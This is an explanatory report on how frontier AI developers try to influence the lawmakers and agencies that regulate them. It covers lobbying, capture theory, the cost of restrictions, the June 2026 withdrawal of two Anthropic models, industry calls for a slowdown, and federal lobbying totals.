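# How AI companies can influence the officials who regulate them: lobbying, promises of future wealth and control of information

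## The companies, the restrictions and the forms of influence

Governments in the United States and Europe have begun to regulate the most capable AI models, and the companies that build those models try to influence the rules. They use many of the same methods as banks, oil companies and drug makers: they hire lobbyists, answer consultations, spend money on elections and recruit former officials. Some have more at stake than companies in those industries usually do, because they earn nearly all their income from the models that a rule might delay or ban. In this report, restrictions are binding rules that delay, forbid or set conditions on the training, release or sale of AI models. Decision-makers are the people who can change a restriction: legislators, regulators, ministers, heads of government and their senior advisers.

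### Who builds frontier models

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The main American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. One way to predict how hard each will fight a restriction is to consider how much of its business would remain if it could no longer train or sell such models.

OpenAI and Anthropic are both frontier-dependent companies, meaning that they would lose most of their income or value if frontier AI were restricted. OpenAI earns its money from ChatGPT and from selling access to the models behind it. Anthropic sells its Claude models, mainly to businesses, and has no older business to fall back on. Its prospectus reported revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier, according to *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026). Anthropic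 then reported $17.0 billion for the third quarter alone. In November it priced its shares at $83 each, valuing the company at more than $1.4 trillion, according to a CNBC story relayed in the Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share*. OpenAI has also filed for a listing, which will probably take place in 2027. Investors who pay such prices are paying more for future models than for present sales, so even a rule that doesn't affect current products can reduce a company's value.

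Google and Meta make most of their money from advertising, and Microsoft from software and cloud computing, so all three could give up frontier models and remain enormous, but they are not neutral. Google and Amazon both hold stakes in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion, the Milwaukee Sun reported, and Google and Microsoft were among the companies that agreed to put a further $26 billion into its listing. Google and Amazon also supply Anthropic with computing systems. A restriction aimed at Anthropic would therefore also cost its shareholders and suppliers money, and they have their own lobbyists.

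xAI, the maker of the Grok models, is harder to place. As a separate company it was frontier-dependent and in poor shape: Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) described billions of dollars in debt and scant revenue. In February 2026 Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX absorbed it, in a share swap that valued xAI at $250 billion and SpaceX at $1 trillion, according to press reports that The Decoder collected. At first this looked like a small AI business inside a large space business. Tunguz, an investor who went through the SpaceX prospectus, found that AI (a segment that includes advertising on the social network X) had brought in 17% of revenue in 2025, while losing about two dollars for every dollar it earned.

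AI's share of SpaceX's revenue then rose quickly, and by the third quarter of 2026 it was more than half, according to Rogers (2026) in *SpaceX’s AI segment now drives more than half its revenue*. Much of that money does not come from Grok. Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, put AI revenue for the quarter at $7.6 billion and attributed the growth to Grok, computing leases, the purchase of the coding company Cursor, and reported deals with Anthropic and Google. Some of SpaceX's AI revenue therefore comes from renting computing power to its rivals. A ban on frontier models would hurt SpaceX badly, but it would still have its rockets and Starlink, a satellite internet service that brought in $11.4 billion in 2025 at a comfortable profit. It belongs with the companies that have other large businesses, though it depends on AI much more than Google or Microsoft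 does.

### The restrictions, and who decides on them

Most of the AI rules in force in December 2026 require developers to disclose information. Few of them can stop a release, and the only one that has stopped a release in the United States was not written for AI models.

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework under which companies give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October analysis in Lawfare, a legal publication, called the result a licensing system in practice. The Information reported that the administration was still refusing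 to release information about the framework in early November. Under such an arrangement, a company that wants a model approved has to convince a small number of officials without a published test to meet.

| Restriction | What it does | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order of June 2026 | Sets up voluntary government testing of top models before release | The president, by a new order |
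| US export controls | Limit foreign sales of advanced AI chips since October 2022; the government also used them against two Anthropic models in June 2026 | The Commerce Department and its Bureau of Industry and Security, the president, Congress |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Makes large developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents | The state legislature and governor; the attorney general enforces it |
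| New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, due to take effect in January 2027 | Imposes similar duties, with a shorter deadline for reporting incidents | The state legislature and governor |
| EU AI Act | Makes developers of the most capable general-purpose models assess and reduce serious risks; the European Commission can order a model off the market | The European Parliament and the member states' governments amend it; the Commission's AI Office enforces it for these models |
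| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill introduced in September 2026 | Would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced development | Both houses of Congress and the president |

Congress could also override the two state laws through preemption, the displacement of state laws by a federal law or policy.

The last column indicates where a company would apply pressure. Opponents of the superintelligence bill, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced, can defeat it by blocking it in one chamber. Loosening the EU Act requires majorities in two institutions. A single agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, administers the American export controls. Ball (2025) pointed out in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that the bureau lacks the money to enforce the chip controls properly and runs on outdated computer systems,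 even though both parties in Congress support its work. Such an agency is likely to depend on the companies it oversees for much of its information.

### Regulatory capture

Lobbying is a direct attempt by a company or its agents to change what a decision-maker does. The revolving door is the movement of people between government posts and jobs in the industry those posts oversee. Regulatory capture differs from both because it is an outcome, in which regulation persistently favours the regulated industry over the public interest.

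The economist George Stigler gave the theory of capture its classic form in 1971, though he did not use the phrase. He argued that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit", whereas many economists then assumed that governments regulate to correct market failures. As Carrigan and Coglianese explain in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, industries want to use the state's power to coerce, which no private party has. They can ask for subsidies, control over who may enter their market, rules that hamper substitute products, or fixed prices. They usually prefer barriers to entry to subsidies, because any newcomer would get a share of a subsidy.

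In Stigler's account, industries get their way because they have more reason than voters to get involved. A company that could gain or lose a fortune from one rule will offer politicians campaign money, fund-raising help and jobs for party members, while a voter who stands to lose a few dollars has no reason even to read the proposal. Stigler concluded that preaching to regulators was pointless, and that the only remedy was to change their political support and reward them on some basis other than their services to the industry.

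The evidence in the 1971 article was thin. Stigler looked at the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the 1930s and found that they were stricter where railway hauls were short and trucks competed with trains. This suggests that railways obtained rules to protect themselves from competition, but geography may also explain the pattern. Carrigan and Coglianese note that long hauls are typical of thinly populated states, where a heavy truck endangers fewer people. Stigler called the results of a second test, on occupational licensing, "not robust". Within about a decade of the article, the United States deregulated airlines, trucking and natural gas, which fits poorly with the theory that industries obtain regulation to keep competitors out. Stigler had conceded, however, that not every large industry gets what it wants.

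Under the theory, an AI developer that fears a ban wants less regulation, but one that can afford to comply with a costly rule may welcome it if smaller rivals cannot. ProMarket (2022), a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, cites as signs of Stigler's lasting relevance Facebook's requests for regulation and Hewlett Packard's push for stricter environmental controls that would raise its rivals' costs. Ball doubts that such lobbying is typical and argues that technology companies have very rarely lobbied for barriers against competitors in recent decades.

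Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, is more suspicious, citing California's 2018 privacy law. Legislators passed it in a hurry to head off a stricter ballot initiative, and relied partly on wording and guidance from lobbyists and industry insiders. The companies worked on the bill's definitions and exemptions rather than trying to kill it, and the finished law burdened small firms more than large ones. The two views could both be right, since companies may rarely ask for a barrier but still shape a law in their favour once they see that some law is coming.

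Whether the California case amounts to capture depends on the definition. *Regulatory Capture* (Dal Bó, 2006), a review of the research, defines it broadly as any process by which special interests affect what the state does, and narrowly as the process by which regulated monopolies come to manipulate the agencies that should control them. Neither definition fits AI well. The broad one would include every persuasive letter to a ministry. The narrow one is meant for cases like an electricity company with its own regulator, whereas frontier AI has several competing developers and, in the United States, no dedicated regulator.

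Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, offer a stricter test. Anyone who alleges capture should define the public interest in terms that others could disprove, show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry, and show that the industry intended this shift and did enough to have plausibly caused it. They also separate strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation or an entirely new regime, from weak capture, where industry influence reduces a rule's benefit without cancelling it. By Dickinson's own account, the California law expanded people's rights, so it is at most a case of weak capture.

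Some famous evidence of capture fails the test. In 1892 the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek the repeal of the law behind the new federal railway commission, because the commission would satisfy the public while supervising the railways in name only. Scholars have quoted the letter for decades as proof of capture, but Carpenter and Moss object that it proves only what one lawyer with a stake in the matter expected to happen. For AI, even the first step of the test is difficult. Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with policy experts in early 2024 for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*. The experts named 14 different goals for regulation, and most did not think that capture had yet occurred in the United States.

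### Persuasion, conflicts of interest and bribery

Companies know things that officials need to know, and a government that refused to hear them would write worse rules. Legitimate persuasion is open argument that others can check and answer. In March 2025 OpenAI sent the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy a letter setting out the AI policies it wanted. As Dickinson recounts, the letter described the Chinese developer DeepSeek as "state-controlled" and recommended that the government ban its models. OpenAI clearly stood to gain from a ban on a competitor, but it made the request under its own name, and others could read the argument and dispute it.

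A conflict of interest arises when a decision-maker stands to gain personally from pleasing the company, even if nobody breaks a law. An official who may go back to the industry, for example, has a private reason to stay on good terms with it. Michael Kratsios, the US government's chief technology officer during the first Trump administration, joined Scale AI, a supplier of training data to AI developers, in 2021. He returned to government in 2025 to head the White House office that received OpenAI's letter. Such moves are legal and do not show that anyone decided anything differently, and governments need people who know the field.

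*A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2023) models how companies exploit that reason by promising well-paid future jobs to lenient officials. Such a job is a deferred reward, a benefit the decision-maker receives only after the decision.

Bribery is the exchange of something of value for an official act. In a hypothetical case, a developer secretly pays a Commerce Department official to drop an order to withdraw the developer's model. Bribery statutes require proof of such a bargain, and an unspoken hope of a job does not prove one. De Chiara and Schwarz argue, in an earlier version of their paper, that jobs and secret payments convey different information, although economists often treat the two as substitutes. When a former official takes a job at a company, colleagues still in government can notice and draw conclusions about their own prospects, which they cannot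 do when a payment is hidden.

Capture can also come about with no reward at all. Ball observes that it often grows out of ordinary contact between regulators and companies, above all in technical fields where the regulator finds it hard not to defer to the people who understand the product. The channels open to AI companies therefore run from plain argument to personal gain:

1. Lobbying of legislators and agencies, in meetings, letters and draft wording for laws.
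2. Election spending, which can reward a friendly legislator or threaten a hostile one.
3. Jobs and shares for individual officials, including benefits that arrive after they leave office.
4. Shares and dividends for the state or the public, which would give a whole government a financial interest in the companies' success.
5. Control of what regulators know about the models, their risks and the likely effects of a rule.

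## What a restriction would cost a frontier AI company

How much a company will spend on these forms of influence depends on what it stands to lose. If a restriction would cost the company L, and some form of influence lowers the probability of that restriction by d, the company's expected loss (the loss multiplied by its probability) falls by d × L. A company that cared only about money would pay up to that amount for the influence.

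Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. If a rule cost the company a tenth of that, L would be $85.2 billion, and each percentage point off the rule's probability would be worth $852 million. OpenAI spent $2.22 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026. That spending would pay for itself if it lowered the probability of this one rule by 0.0026 percentage points, or about one chance in 38,000. Anthropic began trading in November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to Combs (2026), *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX*. If a rule cost Anthropic a tenth of its value, each point would be worth $1.5 billion.

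The 10% is an assumption, and d is very hard to measure because nobody can observe what officials would have decided without the lobbying. Influence also can't remove more risk than there is. If a bill has a 2% chance of becoming law, guaranteeing its defeat lowers the risk by only two percentage points, which is worth $1.7 billion to OpenAI. A company has little reason to fight even a severe bill if it expects the bill to fail.

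### Why companies spend so much less

The most obvious explanation for the gap is diminishing returns. Lobbying can have an enormous average return even when the return on the next dollar is close to zero. A company should keep spending until the last dollar reduces its expected loss by one dollar. With an L of $85.2 billion, another $1 million is worth spending if it lowers the probability of a restriction by about 0.0012 percentage points. Even that small a reduction can be hard to achieve, because legislators have limited time and a tenth lobbyist mostly repeats what nine others have said.

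A company can also benefit from lobbying that it didn't help pay for. Suppose a rule would cost each of five developers $20 billion, and a $30 million campaign would lower the chance of its adoption by a tenth of a percentage point. The campaign would be worth $20 million to each developer and $100 million to all five. No developer would pay for it alone, but all of them would gain if they split the cost evenly. Trade associations exist partly to solve this problem.

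Heavy spending can also backfire. Voters who notice a campaign may conclude that the industry is hiding something, and a legislator may gain more by attacking the company than by helping it. In that case d is negative, meaning the spending has made the rule more likely. The federal lobbying total also excludes election spending, jobs for former officials and offers of shares, any of which may be a better use of the company's money.

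The gap is much older than the AI industry. The economist Gordon Tullock asked in 1972 why interest groups give politicians so little when government decisions are worth so much to them. Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder examined this question for campaign contributions in *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003). They found that individuals, rather than companies, gave most of the money, and that most corporate committees gave well below the legal limit. They also reviewed about 40 studies of whether contributions changed votes in Congress. In roughly three quarters of cases, the contributions had no statistically significant effect or an effect in the wrong direction. They concluded that giving is mainly a way of taking part in politics and only rarely an investment in policy.

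If the study is right, d is near zero for a typical donation and companies are sensible to spend little. But votes in Congress are a narrow measure of influence, since a company may do better by getting a definition changed in committee before anyone votes. The study also predates super PACs, the US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. And low spending could mean that influence is weak, or that it is strong and cheap. A company whose engineers can get a meeting with senior officials at short notice doesn't need a large lobbying budget to be heard.

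### What a pause does to a company with one main product

A pause does more damage to a company that has large fixed bills and nothing else to sell. The calculation so far leaves this out, because it treats a dollar lost by OpenAI the same as a dollar lost by Google. The table compares two invented companies, one of them diversified, during a one-year ban on selling frontier models. Both normally earn $60 billion a year from those models and can still earn $15 billion from older ones during the ban. Both owe $30 billion a year for computing power they have promised to buy, but the diversified company can use half of it in its other businesses.

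| Billions of dollars a year | One main product | Diversified |
|---|---|---|
| AI income before the ban | 60 | 60 |
| AI income during the ban | 15 | 15 |
| Computing bill charged to AI, before and during the ban | 30, then 30 | 30, then 15 |
| Staff and other AI costs | 20 | 20 |
| Profit from other businesses | 0 | 100 |
| Total profit before the ban | 10 | 110 |
| Total profit or loss during the ban | −35 | 80 |

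The ban costs the diversified company $30 billion and the other company $45 billion, so L is 50% larger for the second. Their situations after the ban differ more than their losses do. The diversified company is still very profitable, while the other has to raise $35 billion from investors when the government forbids it to sell its main product, and it may fail if they refuse. It could try to rent out its idle computing power, but many of the likely customers are AI developers under the same ban. Its managers therefore have good reason to treat the rule as their most important problem. Managers at the diversified company have to weigh a fight over AI against other things they want from the same government, such as a lenient merger review.

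Anthropic's finances look like the middle column, with a large cash reserve. In *AI*, the investor newsletter writer Parekh (2026) found about $800 billion in commitments to buy computing power in the company's prospectus. They include about $161 billion in five-year leases for systems built on Google's chips, an average of about $32 billion a year. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $11.6 billion, spent 48% of it on computing, and reported an operating profit of $974 million, its first in the six quarters the prospectus covers. Losing 9% of that quarter's revenue, with costs unchanged, would have eliminated the profit.

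It would not have gone bankrupt, though. Parekh put its cash and short-term investments at $131.7 billion at the end of June, and its listing in November raised another $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. If we assume the $800 billion fell due evenly over ten years, that money would pay the computing bills for a little over two and a half years without any income. A pause of a few months would be expensive, but one that lasted years, or that investors expected to last years, could destroy the company.

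SpaceX's AI business was losing so much money in 2025 that a pause might have saved the company some cash while lowering the value of its shares. SpaceX raised $75 billion when it went public in June, CBS News reported, and could pay for a pause partly with its satellite internet profits. A ban would hurt it more now than a year ago because AI makes up a much larger share of its revenue.

Risk factors take up 94 pages of Anthropic's 335-page prospectus, and they include political risk. They cover a dispute that began when Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for any lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). President Trump said in February that he had told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Department of War declared the company a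 supply-chain risk. Anthropic warned investors that the dispute could drive customers away regardless of how the court cases ended.

A limit on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more capable AI, could be especially costly for Anthropic. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the company's prospectus as making self-improvement the core of its business plan. On this reading, Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it didn't achieve self-improvement.

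### The withdrawal of June 2026

On June 12, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department barred the company from giving foreigners access to them. Anthropic had to withdraw the models and switched both off for everyone, according to *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026). The order followed a report that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to a company statement published by MLex (2026). Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest shareholders and also sells competing models.

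The two sides disagreed about how serious the flaw was. Anthropic called it minor and said rival models could produce the same information without any trick (Roytburg, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*). Dozens of security executives signed a letter supporting Anthropic. David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, said the company had refused to fix the problem. The department lifted the order on June 30. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new filter that blocked the reported method in more than 99% of cases, while Mythos 5 was at first available again only to organizations in the United States.

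The best available estimate of the cost comes from a forecasting company, in FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026). It compared its forecasts for Anthropic before and during the withdrawal:

- Its central forecast of annual revenue in May 2027 stayed at $93 billion, because Anthropic's older models, including those behind its popular coding product, remained on sale.
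- The chance that Anthropic would list its shares by late May 2027 fell from about 88% to 78%.
- The low end of its range for Anthropic's market value, with a one-in-ten chance of a worse result, fell from $750 billion to $627 billion. After the order ended, it recovered to about $720 billion.

These are one forecaster's judgments, but later events fit them. Anthropic made its first operating profit in the second quarter, which contained nearly the whole withdrawal. Revenue more than doubled that quarter, then growth slowed to about 45% in the third. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown mainly to stronger competition and complaints about Anthropic's own models, including Fable's rules on keeping customers' data. Anthropic still went public in November at a higher value than FutureSearch's central forecast of about $1.1 trillion.

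A withdrawal of 19 days therefore did little lasting damage, but it changed investors' view of the risk. They now knew that the government could take the company's best product off the market overnight. Anthropic (2026) had announced only on June 1 that it had filed draft papers for its listing. David Linthicum, an analyst interviewed by Roytburg, expected the company and the administration to settle their dispute and then repeat it within weeks, with another trip to Washington each time. Anthropic sent senior technical staff there that weekend to argue against the order. Because so few officials make the decision, meeting them may help a company more than advertising would.

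A company may also want good relations with the government to avoid becoming the target of a restriction that its competitors escape. In August a federal district court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic in the dispute over military use, though an appeals panel upheld the supply-chain designation in September. The August ruling did not concern the June export order, and the reported flaw gave the government a separate reason to issue that order. But other companies that watched these events may still decide that criticizing the administration is risky.

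### Concentrated interests and Callander's race

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why a small group with a lot at stake often defeats a much larger one. Each member of a large group gains from a shared success whether or not they worked for it, so most free-ride, leaving the work to others. In a small group, one member's share of the gain may be large enough to justify paying for the whole effort. Stigler's theory of regulation relies on the same imbalance. Frontier AI has about six major American developers, so free-riding is a milder problem for them than for an industry with thousands of firms.

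This account is harder to apply to the public. In Stigler's examples each voter loses a few dollars, but someone who thinks AI might cause a catastrophe has a great deal at stake. Even so, one person's letter to a senator barely changes the outcome, so Olson's problem remains. Some people organize anyway. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that more than 100 protesters gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day the company went public, just after a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

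In *Regulating AI*, Callander (2025) extends Olson's argument by considering how an industry's power grows over time. Governments would ideally regulate a new technology before its industry becomes powerful, but at that stage they don't know which rules are needed. They learn about harms mostly by watching people use the technology, and wider use makes the industry bigger. As the industry grows, it gains political power, which it uses to block new rules. Regulators therefore have to work out which rules are needed while they can still impose them.

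In Callander's account, an industry's political power depends on four things: how many votes its workers and suppliers represent, how much the public sympathizes with it, how much money it has, and whether its supporters live where elections are close. AI companies have a lot of money but employ few people for their size, although data center construction brings work to many districts. Stock market listings may give them more supporters, because anyone whose pension fund holds Anthropic shares has a small interest in its success.

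Callander doesn't test the argument, but the industry's rapid growth makes it more pressing. Anthropic's revenue was $376 million in the first quarter of 2025, just before Callander finished the paper, and about 31 times that in the second quarter of 2026. Still, the executive branch clearly had not lost the power to act. The June order against a company worth nearly $1 trillion was severe and took effect within hours. But that order used an existing export law, and Callander's worry applies more to new legislation, which a well-funded opponent has many more chances to stop.

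### Why a company may ask for a restriction

Powerful companies may also use their power against newcomers. Callander expects the first companies in a market to lobby for technical standards that suit their own methods. Such standards are a version of the barriers to entry in Stigler's theory, and they give a developer one reason to want regulation. A developer also has reasons to want regulation that don't involve hindering rivals.

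The loss L depends on which companies have to obey the rule. If OpenAI alone had to stop training for six months, its customers could move to Anthropic or Google. If all three had to stop, each would keep selling its current models and none would fall behind the others. The same rule might cost a company a tenth of its value in the first case and very little in the second. A company that fears an accident might even gain from a pause that applied to all of them.

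Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn built a formal model of the race among AI firms, summarized by UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's school of public policy. Firms in the model divide their resources between speed and safety. Each wants to be first to build AI that matches humans across a wide range of tasks, but a disaster caused by any of them would hurt them all. As more firms join, each puts a larger share into speed. A firm may keep racing even when it expects the race to do more harm than good, because dropping out would not protect it from a disaster caused by another firm. Such firms can sincerely want a common rule while still trying to win the race without one.

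Several companies have now asked for a restriction. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of frontier developers, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to slow AI development, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026). Critics accused the signatories of seeking regulatory capture, and of asking the government to stop work that they could stop themselves. In September Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) proposed placing outside evaluators in the companies, then agreeing on limits among companies in democratic countries, and finally seeking agreement with authoritarian governments. He wrote that coordination would let developers do safety work without giving up commercial advantage.

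Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. Limiting every company's pace tends to preserve their ranking, so the leader has the most to gain. Karpf allowed that Amodei's concern might be genuine but objected to letting the industry police itself. The leader's motive can't fully explain support for the proposal, however, because the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, also responded favourably to it.

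The proposals became more specific on November 30, when *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, limit recursive self-improvement, and slow frontier development. Amodei also wanted the law to block the training or release of models that reach certain capability levels without matching safety improvements, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). Nolan describes a further suggestion that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to help build the next one.

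Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made their own proposal the same day, according to The Next Web. Developers would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman suggested measuring ability by how well a model predicts text. Four days later Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, objected that companies could easily game this measure and that it misses much of what makes models capable. Kaplan may well be right on the technical point, but the choice of measure also determines which company reaches a limit first, so companies that agree that a rule is needed can still lobby hard over its wording.

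A company's willingness to accept costs is some evidence of sincerity. Anthropic said it would delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and was moving more than 100 technical employees to safety and security work. This is a real but modest sacrifice. Rojas (2026) noted in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the delay doesn't affect any model now on sale. Anthropic is also trying a waiting period of only 14 days rather than 60 to 90. Still, it went further than investors had reason to expect. A month earlier, Mowshowitz had concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would slow down only if the whole industry did. The legal limit on recursive self-improvement that Amodei requested would cost the company more, because it would affect the plan Anthropic had just presented to shareholders.

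Anthropic's shares rose after the announcement. Nolan reported a gain of roughly 7% when the market opened that morning, which at the listing price would add about $100 billion to the company's value. One possible reason is that customers and governments give more attention to a developer they trust. But rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption had circulated over the weekend, and the shares had been trading for less than two weeks, so the rise is weak evidence that caution increases a company's value. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* explains that Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' interests against the long-term benefit of humanity. Its managers therefore have legal room to accept a restriction that lowers its value, and the d × L calculation, which assumes that only money counts, may overstate how hard they will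 fight one.

AI developers that agree to slow down together may break antitrust law, because they would be competitors jointly limiting what they produce. Amodei acknowledged in September that some forms of coordination would be "legally challenging" without government support. He had asked the government for a narrow waiver that would allow safety talks, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, the Associated Press reported. The public statements alone do not prove that an agreement exists.

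The legal risk gives these companies another reason to seek a binding rule. Under a doctrine the US Supreme Court developed in the 1960s, companies can generally lobby together for a law without breaking antitrust law, even if the law would reduce competition. AI companies can therefore jointly lobby Congress to require a delay in new models, though they could face an antitrust case if they privately agreed to the same delay.

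## Lobbying of legislators and agencies

Joint appeals to Congress are unusual. Most lobbying is routine work by a company's own staff and the firms it hires, and much of it is not about whether a law should exist.

### What lobbyists do

Lobbyists first need time with a decision-maker or the aides who prepare the decision. A meeting doesn't guarantee anything, but officials can't act on an objection that nobody has raised. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's lobbyists met members of both chambers of Congress and officials at the White House, the Commerce Department and the Treasury, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Some executives have more direct access. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia received seats on a White House advisory council on AI, according to *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech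 Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026), an analysis by the political reform group Issue One.

Lobbyists also supply draft text and analysis. A bill on frontier models has to define the term, usually by the computing power or money used to train a model. The companies know better than any committee aide which models a threshold would cover, and changing one number can exempt a company. An aide may know that a company's draft favors the company and still use it, because the alternative is to write a technical definition without help.

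*Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006), by the political scientist Richard Hall and the economist Alan Deardorff, models lobbying as help for legislators. In the model, a legislator cares about several issues but has too little time and staff to make progress on all of them. A lobbyist who provides research, draft amendments and vote counts reduces the time and staff needed to work on one of those issues. The legislator then puts more effort into that issue, though their opinions stay the same. The model offers an explanation for why lobbyists spend so much time with legislators who already agree with them. Older theories, which treated lobbying either as persuasion or as trading money for votes, don't explain this very well.

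Suppose an amendment takes 40 hours to prepare and a senator's office can spare 10 hours a week for AI. The office would need four weeks, by which time the committee may have voted. If a company's lobbyists do 30 hours of the work, the amendment is ready in one week. A senator who opposed the amendment would have no use for that help. The model may also explain why studies of votes in Congress, such as those that Ansolabehere and colleagues reviewed, find so little influence, because a subsidy affects which proposals exist and how well they are drafted before anyone votes.

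Hall and Deardorff assume that legislators know which policies they want. Many have no settled view on how to regulate frontier models, and a company's analysis may give them a goal as well as the means to pursue it. It is then hard to tell whether the company is subsidizing the legislators' work or persuading them.

Companies can also move a dispute to a branch or level of government where they expect better treatment. A developer that loses in a state legislature can ask the governor to veto the bill, ask Congress to override the state, or ask the president to act without Congress. Each move takes the decision away from the legislators it failed to convince, and a governor or president can often decide alone.

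### Federal lobbying totals

Companies whose business depends on frontier AI started lobbying in Washington late. Anthropic began in March 2024. Axios (2024) reported that in the third quarter of that year, Anthropic spent $220,000 on lobbying and OpenAI spent $430,000. Both now spend several times as much, but Meta still spends far more than either.

| Federal lobbying, millions of dollars | First quarter of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 |
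|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.36 | 1.56 | 1.97 |
| OpenAI | 0.56 | 1.02 | 1.20 |
| Meta | about 8.0 | 7.1 | 5.99 |

Anthropic spent about $1.6 million on lobbying in the first quarter of 2026, and OpenAI spent about $1 million. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) reported that these were records for both companies. Both broke those records in the second quarter. The first-quarter figures come from Munis (2026), *Big Tech is spending $226,000 a day on lobbying Congress*, and the second-quarter figures come from Quartz (2026).

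Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, the most of any large technology company (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026). It spent $5.8 million in the same quarter of 2025 (Axios, *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up*, 2025). Spending by AI specialists grew much faster. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, up 23% from the second quarter and 61% from a year earlier, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) by the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group.

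The $7.5 million doesn't fit the other figures. Issue One found that Nvidia spent $1.25 million in the second quarter, which brings the three companies' total for that quarter to $4.42 million. POGO's growth rate implies about $6.1 million. POGO may have counted the fees reported by outside lobbying firms twice, since the companies' own totals normally include them. If it counted the same way in each quarter, its growth rates are more useful than its dollar amounts. Totals for larger companies vary too. Google reported $3.57 million for the second quarter, while Issue One counted $5.3 million for its parent company, Alphabet, which files through several subsidiaries.

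Some AI companies share lobbyists. Issue One counted 324 lobbyists paid by Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI in the second quarter. Of these, 31 came from outside firms that represented at least two of the six companies.

Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* reports a much larger figure, almost $130 million, for what Washington lobbying firms earned from AI-related work in 2025. This leaves out companies' own lobbying staff but includes contracts in which AI was only one of several subjects, because firms don't have to divide their fees by issue. Some of the money paid for lobbying against the AI companies. The Recording Industry Association of America, which wants stronger copyright protection against AI training, paid lobbyists more than $1 million. Other spending never appears in the records. For example, the lobbying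 firm Forbes Tate advises a defense AI company, TurbineOne, on its messaging without registering as its lobbyist, so nobody has to disclose the fees.

### Subjects without positions

US law requires lobbyists to name the subjects and bills they worked on and the chambers and agencies they contacted, but not the side they took. A reader can sometimes guess the side. For example, Anthropic's filing for the first quarter of 2026 listed military procurement, supply-chain risk and "acceptable use policy", which were the subjects of its dispute with the Pentagon.

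Lobbying filings on export controls are harder to interpret. Axios reported that Anthropic, Nvidia and Nvidia's competitor AMD all lobbied on the subject in early 2026. Anthropic has publicly called for tighter limits on chip sales to China, while Nvidia wants looser ones, but the subject listed in a filing does not show which side a company takes. After June, "export controls" in an Anthropic filing could also refer to the order that had forced the company to withdraw its own models.

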